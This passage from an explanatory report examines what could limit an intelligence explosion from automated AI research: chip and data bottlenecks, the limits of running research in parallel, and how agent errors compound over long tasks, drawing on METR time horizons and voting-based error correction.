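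These rates suggest how far historical data could overstate r for a period of fixed compute. For the same growth in research effort, the small-scale rate gives an r less than half as large as the frontier rate does. Scale dependence also makes small experiments less informative, because an algorithm that is excellent at frontier scale may look unremarkable in a small test. AI researchers could test each idea at several small sizes and project the trend, but they would need to know when such projections are reliable.

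Some evidence suggests the gap is smaller than this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year for a model that is tiny by current standards. So the slow rate at small scale may apply only to models even smaller than GPT-2, or only to some kinds of improvement.

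### When AI can do only some of the work

Tadepalli considers a different shortage. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. Here σ measures how well more work on one research task makes up for less work on another, so it needn't equal the σ between labour and chips. However much AI labour is available, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now the capacity of the human researchers alone.

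If AI can do 90% of tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other 10%, which then get ten times as much human attention as before. When σ is near 0, all tasks have to advance together, so total capacity can rise at most tenfold, the same limit as under Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human work, and this contributes another factor of ten.

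| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human capacity | 4 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times | 10 billion times |

The highest of these limits would rarely matter, because AI labour would run short first. If AI can do 90% of tasks and supplies 1,000 times as much labour as the human staff, Tadepalli's model gives 92 times human capacity at σ = 0.5, which is close to the limit. At σ = 0.8 it gives about 490 times, far below the limit of 100,000. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's GATE model. Comparable models use values from 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, which is a weak guide to research.

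The limit also rises as AI learns to do more. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every task that takes a skilled person up to a certain time, and none that take longer. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of this maximum time automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At σ = 0.61, each doubling raises the limit about tenfold.

But some short tasks are difficult for AI. An experienced researcher might need only an hour to decide which of ten ideas should get next month's chips, and AI could still be bad at it. Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck. They also report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, yet do poorly at complex debugging. If a few tasks like these cannot be automated, α could stop rising even while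 AI completes increasingly long projects.

Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model, so the finding that acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments. A company could be short of both chips and human researchers, and fixing one shortage would help only until the other limited progress.

### Training data

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues say that slow growth in training data might hold back software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that share this concern, but also one by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it lets models learn more from the same data. If they are right, better algorithms would relieve a shortage. Even if they are wrong, a shortage could still leave room for the narrow acceleration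 described in the last section. There are hardly any public estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so it is hard to tell how scarce data already is.

### More chips and more money

All the ceilings on compute discussed so far assume that the number and quality of chips stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. In their model, AI also does research on hardware and in other fields, and an advance in one field can make researchers in another more productive. AI also raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so software research doesn't have to sustain the acceleration by itself.

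Hardware research is especially important because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other fields. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the same research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. They also calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth.

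That figure is so low partly because they set σ to 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do, which assumes there is no ceiling. With σ below 1, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues show that AI can offset this by taking over new tasks quickly enough, just as Tadepalli's limit rises with α. They also warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. In their fastest published example, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. That calculation also leaves out bottlenecks.

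Hardware loops may be more powerful than the software loop but slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to take longer than feedback within AI research. The hardware loops therefore support forecasts of rapid growth over many years better than forecasts of an explosion within a single year.

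Even ordinary growth in the chip supply would raise the ceiling, which is proportional to compute in the CES formula. Davidson and colleagues note that the total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued and research kept its share of the chips, a ceiling of 32 times today's pace would rise to about 340 times in two years. But if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, the ceiling wouldn't rise if training runs grew as fast as the chip supply, because the number of those experiments would stay the same. A company could keep its largest model the same size and use the extra chips for experiments, but it would give up the gains from training a larger one.

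## Parallel research: what many copies can share and what must happen in order

Suppose an AI company had all the chips it wanted for experiments, and AI that could do every research task. It would still have to find useful work for all its AI researchers at the same time. This gets harder as the number of researchers grows and as more of the work has to wait for earlier results.

### The size of the AI workforce

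Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research problems, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count each run as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 5 × 10^5 gives 20 million. A day's work might take ten times as many tokens, or a tenth as many, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

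The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), which gives a median estimate of 7 million workers and a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens a day's work takes. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, the 19 trillion tokens OpenAI was then generating each day were equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which makes the same output equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

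Epoch AI counted only tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues estimate a future workforce, assuming that AI as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it cost ten times as much, the workforce would be a tenth the size. Both calculations include the chips that now serve customers, so a company that put this whole workforce on research would have to shut down its products.

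The number is also growing quickly. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. If both trends continued and OpenAI kept spending the same share of its compute budget on running models, it could get about 40 times as much work of a given quality each year as it did the year before.

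A "researcher" in these estimates is an amount of work, not necessarily one copy of a model. One researcher's daily work is 5 × 10^5 tokens, or about 17 tokens a second over eight hours. A copy that wrote 100 tokens a second, day and night, would do 17 days' worth of human work every day, so about 1.2 million copies could do the work of 20 million researchers. Faster copies can shorten a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the last, but additional copies can't.

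### Why twice as many researchers may not make twice the progress

A car maker that builds a second, identical factory can make twice as many cars, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has found it. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from this difference. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

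Several teams can still usefully attempt the same problem in different ways. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, treats this as a hedge against uncertainty. When a few attempts are likely to be worth far more than the rest, it makes sense to run more attempts the less each one costs. But if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts will solve it 65% of the time and forty will solve it 99% of the time, so another thousand would add almost nothing. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas, so their attempts are not fully independent.

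The idea-production equation accounts for duplication with the exponent λ, but it puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.75 and a company replaces 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI researchers of equal ability, research effort rises 10,000-fold and progress becomes 1,000 times faster. A year's progress then takes less than nine hours. Another 10,000-fold increase would cut that to about half a minute. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this implication by letting the returns to extra researchers vary, but that requires estimating how quickly those returns fall.

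### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

Trammell gives the example of a factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so a larger team would be useful. Trammell calls this kind of tool "parallelization technology". Another example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

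In Trammell's model, effective research effort is either the effort available or the most that current parallelization technology can use at once, whichever is smaller. Further research can raise that maximum. Trammell thinks that in the past it usually rose fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the bigger problem. Automation could change this by making researchers plentiful very quickly.

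The outcome then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling has no effect, and any intelligence explosion proceeds as the standard model predicts. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress, but the progress won't keep accelerating.

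The three outcomes can be compared using Chan and colleagues' example from the section on growth theory, in which progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months. Each time software quality doubles in that example, the AI workforce's contribution (E^λ) rises 2.6-fold. It would only need to double to keep growth steady, so growth becomes 31% faster. The table shows what would happen if a ceiling on the AI workforce's contribution applied from the start.

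| Rise in the ceiling each time software quality doubles | Effect on the growth rate | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold or more | 31% faster after each doubling | 17 months |
| 2.3-fold | 14% faster after each doubling | 33 months |
| 2-fold | roughly none | never |

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so the lower two rows are only illustrations. But they show that a small difference in this unknown rate could double the time an explosion takes or prevent one. In this model, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips still requires returns to research effort (r) above 1, but that is no longer enough.

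Trammell still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for one incomplete, especially as a guide to its timing. Trammell and Korinek's earlier review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), also made the result depend on parallelizability. In their analysis, automating research alone could speed up growth if research is highly parallelizable, but might otherwise leave growth rates bounded.

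### Work that has to happen in order

Researchers have to use the results of some experiments to choose the next ones, because no number of chips would let a company run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them all.

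How much research must happen in order depends on whether improvements interact. Suppose a new training method requires ten yes-or-no design choices. Researchers can test all ten at the same time if the choices don't affect each other, but they need ten rounds of experiments if the right answer to each depends on the answers before it. They could skip the wait by testing every combination at once, but that would take 1,024 experiments for ten choices and over a million for twenty. More researchers and chips can replace some of the waiting, but the number of experiments needed doubles with each added choice.

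Training a model is also sequential, because each step slightly adjusts the parameters produced by the previous one. More chips let each step use more data, but the steps must still run in order. Chan and colleagues consider months-long training runs the most significant of the slow processes in AI research, and say there is no direct evidence of how much these processes could hold back progress.

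*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent several weeks looking for better model designs. About 90% of that time went on training models or waiting in a queue for chips. By Amdahl's law, an agent that thought infinitely fast would have finished only about 10% sooner. More chips could have shortened the queue, though, and this was one agent working on one problem.

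### How the time between rounds shapes acceleration

Each cycle of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion also takes time. An AI system has to find an improvement, and someone has to use it to build a better system, before that system can start on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time".

Suppose each generation of software takes three months, and the first four generations multiply software quality by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, software is 1,024 times better, and its quality is growing faster than exponentially. But quality can't become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of generations will have passed, each with a finite gain.

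Now suppose each generation adds the same fixed amount, but the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations fit into one year, so in the model software quality becomes infinite within that year, even though no improvement is larger than the first. Ord proves that quality can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit, and larger improvements can't make up for this.

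Real loops take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Each of the longer loops probably has a minimum time as well.

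In a scenario Ord considers quite plausible, AI progress accelerates while automation shortens the generation time from human to machine timescales. Once the generation time stops falling, progress continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate until it nears some limit and levels off. This could still be enough for Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, which requires progress to become ten times faster but not to keep accelerating.

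Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how delays could limit the growth of AI capability. Burtsev's "reproduction number", R, is the strength of the feedback loop divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra gain in capability grows over time. Adding researchers speeds up this growth, but its rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. With R at 1.5 and a delay of three months, a small gain can grow at most about fivefold in a year, however many researchers the company adds. Halving the delay would raise the maximum to about 26-fold. Burtsev notes that limits on coordination and on how much work can be done in parallel could keep growth below these maximums.

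### What copies can do that human teams cannot

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new copies start with the same weights (the trained parameters that hold what a model has learned) and can start with the same background information. They can share code and experiment logs, and they don't need onboarding or years of education. Switching from human to AI research could therefore greatly raise the limit on useful effort in a single step. There would still be a limit, and it would have to keep rising as the workforce grew.

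Agents that share everything don't necessarily divide the work well. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three agents without assigned tasks all wrote code for the same missing feature, and none of their versions improved the score. *Claim Plane* (2026) made parallel coding agents much more reliable, but mostly by having them take turns. *GitSwarm* (2026) warns that even when agents with a shared record of experiments make steady progress, it isn't clear how much they benefit from each other's discoveries.

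Copies may become smarter as well as more numerous. This is probably the best reply to Trammell's argument, because an AI with better research taste needs fewer rounds of experiments to reach the same result. Trammell accepts that AI could improve its research taste much faster than people can, and suggests two more advantages. AI researchers presumably won't leave to start competing companies, and developers could eventually make them more varied in their thinking than a human team of the same size, though at present they are much less varied. Trammell's example of why variety matters is quantum mechanics, where Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress than 100 copies of Einstein would have.

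Companies can keep improving an existing model without waiting for a full training run. They can train it further, give it better tools, and put each new version to work on research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues think this might avoid the delay but don't know how much improvement it allows. Ord's point about short loops suggests that the gains would eventually run out without a new underlying model.

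More efficient training could shorten the full runs too. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run that takes three months today would take one month next year on the same chips, but the resulting model would be only as capable as today's. An intelligence explosion requires both shorter runs and better models, and the more of the efficiency gain a company uses for one, the less it has for the other.

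Trammell proposes measuring how much extra researchers help by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The results would show when additional agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers could also test whether past improvements to NanoGPT work on their own or only in combination with earlier ones. If most work on their own, a larger team could have found them at the same time. Because NanoGPT is so small, either test would reveal more about coordination than about delays from months-long training runs.

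## Experiments on reliability: how errors add up over long tasks

The limits in the last two sections would apply even if AI agents finished every project they started. But agents make mistakes, and a longer project gives them more chances to make one that could ruin it. Forecasts in which agents do months of research therefore depend on how often agents make such mistakes and how often they fix them.

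### The arithmetic of compounding errors

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would therefore finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable would finish it 90% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. For a 50% success rate, that length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. So an improvement that looks tiny on a single-step test can let an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

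Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of a task is the same however far the agent has got. The minutes are those a skilled person would need for the work. With a hazard rate of λ, an agent gets through a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), so the longest task it completes with probability p is −ln(p)/λ. Dividing this by the length for 50% removes λ:

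T(p) / T(50%) = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The ratio of task length at a given success rate to task length at 50% is 0.32 for a success rate of 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the tasks another ten times shorter. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

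### METR's time horizons

Ord's analysis used data from METR, which measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled contractors to do the tasks as quickly as they can and averages their successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%.

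A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 50% horizons of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two hours for OpenAI's o3, and 5.3 hours (interval 2.8 to 12 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's later figures, lists about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

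When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The strongest models also fail so few of the tasks that METR can't accurately measure the limits of their abilities.

The 50% horizon of the best available model has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Increasing the horizon from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, requires 3.3 doublings. That would take about 10 months at the fastest of these rates and 21 months at the slowest.

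If the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about six doublings later. At the same doubling rates, that is a delay of 1.5 to 3.3 years. A forecast that agents will soon "do month-long projects" could be right for 50% reliability but years too early for work that has to succeed the first time.

### Does the hazard rate stay constant?

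The constant-hazard model fitted the first data fairly well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter as long. But in February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

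The choice of curve has little effect near a 50% success rate but a large effect elsewhere. Every curve in this table has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The logistic row assumes an 80% horizon a quarter as long, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
| METR's logistic curve | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 9% |
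| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 6% |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the data can't show which curve's 99% horizon is right. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For month-long projects (160 hours), both curves predict far higher success rates than a constant hazard rate does, but METR hasn't tested tasks nearly that long.

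A falling hazard curve doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the others. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If the overall hazard stayed constant, it would complete only 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it actually completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot rule it out. They are even compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

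Repeated runs of the same task help show whether an agent fails at random or consistently fails on particular tasks. If it has a 50% chance of completing each task of a certain length, two runs of one task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's results are between these two cases. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on a third, and has mixed results on the remaining third.

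When Zhao took this agreement between runs into account, METR's data no longer showed a falling hazard. The hazard seemed to rise for most of the leading models, but in the newer task set this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The calculation also assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested whether models complete the same steps less reliably when the whole task is longer, using chains of simple calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the difference.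 If something similar happens in larger models and real projects, multiplying success rates from short tasks will overestimate performance on long ones.

### Controlled tests of long execution

METR's longer tasks are often also harder. To separate length from difficulty, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needed no planning, and almost every model got the first turn right. But when models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best of those tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

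The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models had this weakness too, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

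Sinha and colleagues then asked reasoning models to do as many additions as possible in a single turn. At an accuracy of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The formula for compounding errors implies that GPT-5 made roughly one fatal error per 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet one per 2,000. These are 2025 models and the task is narrow, but the results show how much a lower error rate lengthens the tasks a model can complete.

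An even longer test used a weaker model and a better procedure. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call to the model produced one move and the resulting position. The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning.

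If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose one vote in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, the system would have essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation needed per step rises very slowly as tasks get longer.

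This is impressive evidence that compounding errors don't have to stop long tasks, but the puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, the steps were about equally easy, and errors rarely recurred at the same step. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a related result for a calculation that had 196 dependent tool calls and also used repeated sampling to make the arithmetic reliable.

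### Errors that repeat

Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player must swap two rows of pieces. Most moves were very easy for the models, but on a few hard ones they were wrong more than half the time. Once the right answer is in the minority, voting makes accuracy worse. If 40% of votes are right, for example, requiring a three-vote lead gives the right answer only 23% of the time.

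With 15 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 255 moves. GPT-5.2, set to use little reasoning, never solved it when each call produced one move and voting decided between the answers. The model solved the puzzle every time with LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose. When votes disagree, LEAD has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and then compares the predictions. Looking ahead lets the model notice when a wrong move causes problems later. Breaking work into tiny independent pieces therefore makes random errors easy to remove, but it also removes the context a model needs to catch more persistent errors.

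Current frontier models make both kinds of error, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the same five succeeded on only 86% of groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%.

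If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models do considerably better because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries. More tries do little to fix these errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of a correct answer was 97.8% with one try and 97.9% with the best of four, but the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, improved from 69% to 84% with four tries.

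These are not typical error rates, because Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools and kept only questions that at least one model in their trials had got wrong. They found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. People also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original versions right. Still, the results suggest that averages across single tries don't show how an agent will behave when a workflow depends on repeating the same kind of step.

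### Recovering from mistakes

An agent that repairs its mistakes can make more of them and still finish a long task. If it makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs half of those errors, its rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.5%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is 90%, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. For a given chance of success, repairing half of all errors doubles the length of task an agent can complete, and repairing 90% makes it ten times longer.

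*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are at roughly the first of these levels. It examined 1,403 errors by agents browsing the web, editing documents or moving between applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. On desktop tasks, the recovery rate ranged from 46% to 66% across three models. For GPT-5 on web tasks it was 33%, although those records had no screenshots, which made recoveries harder to confirm. All four models are well behind the best current ones, so today's agents may do better.

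Errors that agents don't notice can last a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from errors.

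Several results suggest that agents are bad at finding their own errors without outside help. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a test in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones. According to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models also have more trouble locating the first error in longer records. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which the strongest of three models corrected only 17% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 27%. One proposed explanation is that better models make fewer errors, but those that remain are deeper and harder to spot. However, the experiment used much weaker models than today's, and recovery seems to be improving over the long term. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability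 to adapt to mistakes.

### Checking and retrying

An agent whose work is checked perfectly can try again after each failure, but tries at the same task are not independent, and neither are parallel attempts by copies of one model. Four independent tries would raise a 50% success rate to 94%. But if an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and sometimes succeeds on the rest, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks of about two hours, even unlimited retries could raise its success rate to only 67%.

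How often the agent checks its work also matters. Suppose it has to complete 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step. If it can check only at the end, it will need about 23,000 full attempts on average, or 23 million steps, to get one without an error. If it can check after every ten steps and redo any block that contains an error, it will need only about 1,106 steps on average. Frequent checks make the expected number of steps grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than exponentially. So a long project in which an agent can test each part may be easier than a much shorter one in which errors stay hidden until the end.

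Most checks are imperfect. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the check accepts an answer. If a fraction p of the agent's answers are right, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If half of the agent's answers are right and the check lets through 10% of the wrong ones, 91% of accepted answers are right. If the check lets through half of the wrong ones, the figure is only 67%, and extra tries can't improve it. The same check is less useful on harder problems. If only 10% of the agent's answers are right and the check lets through 10% of the wrong ones, just 53% of accepted answers are right.

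This is why checking and retrying work best in fields such as programming and formal mathematics. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, and a proof checker accepts essentially no wrong proofs. An agent can try thousands of times at little cost, which helps as long as each try has some chance of success. It is much harder to verify that a research question is worth a month of work, or that a surprising result isn't due to a flaw in the experiment.

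### What benchmark tasks leave out

Most of METR's tasks resemble the easy cases. METR designs them to be self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scorable. The contractors whose times serve as the human baseline have as little context for each task as the AI does. An employee who already knew the code might be much faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

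Ord adds that METR's tasks involve no interaction with other agents and have loose limits on resources. We can therefore learn little from them about errors that pass between copies of a model. Studying those errors requires experiments on teams of agents. A long time horizon also doesn't show how much an agent helps a working developer.

Time horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

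*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. By contrast, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* had trouble keeping track of many items, reconciling conflicting sources, and noticing when information had changed. They often completed part of a task, though, and GPT-5.5 earned about half of the available credit when graders counted partial progress. Partial work could be useful if a person finished it, but not if another agent relied on it without checking.

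In AI research, checking work often requires an experiment. An agent can find out within minutes whether its code runs, but it may need weeks of training on many chips to learn whether an idea works in a large model. Each retry uses experimental compute that may already be scarce, and a mistake that stays hidden until the end of a three-month training run delays the work by three months, however quickly the agent thinks.

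## Experiments on teams of AI agents

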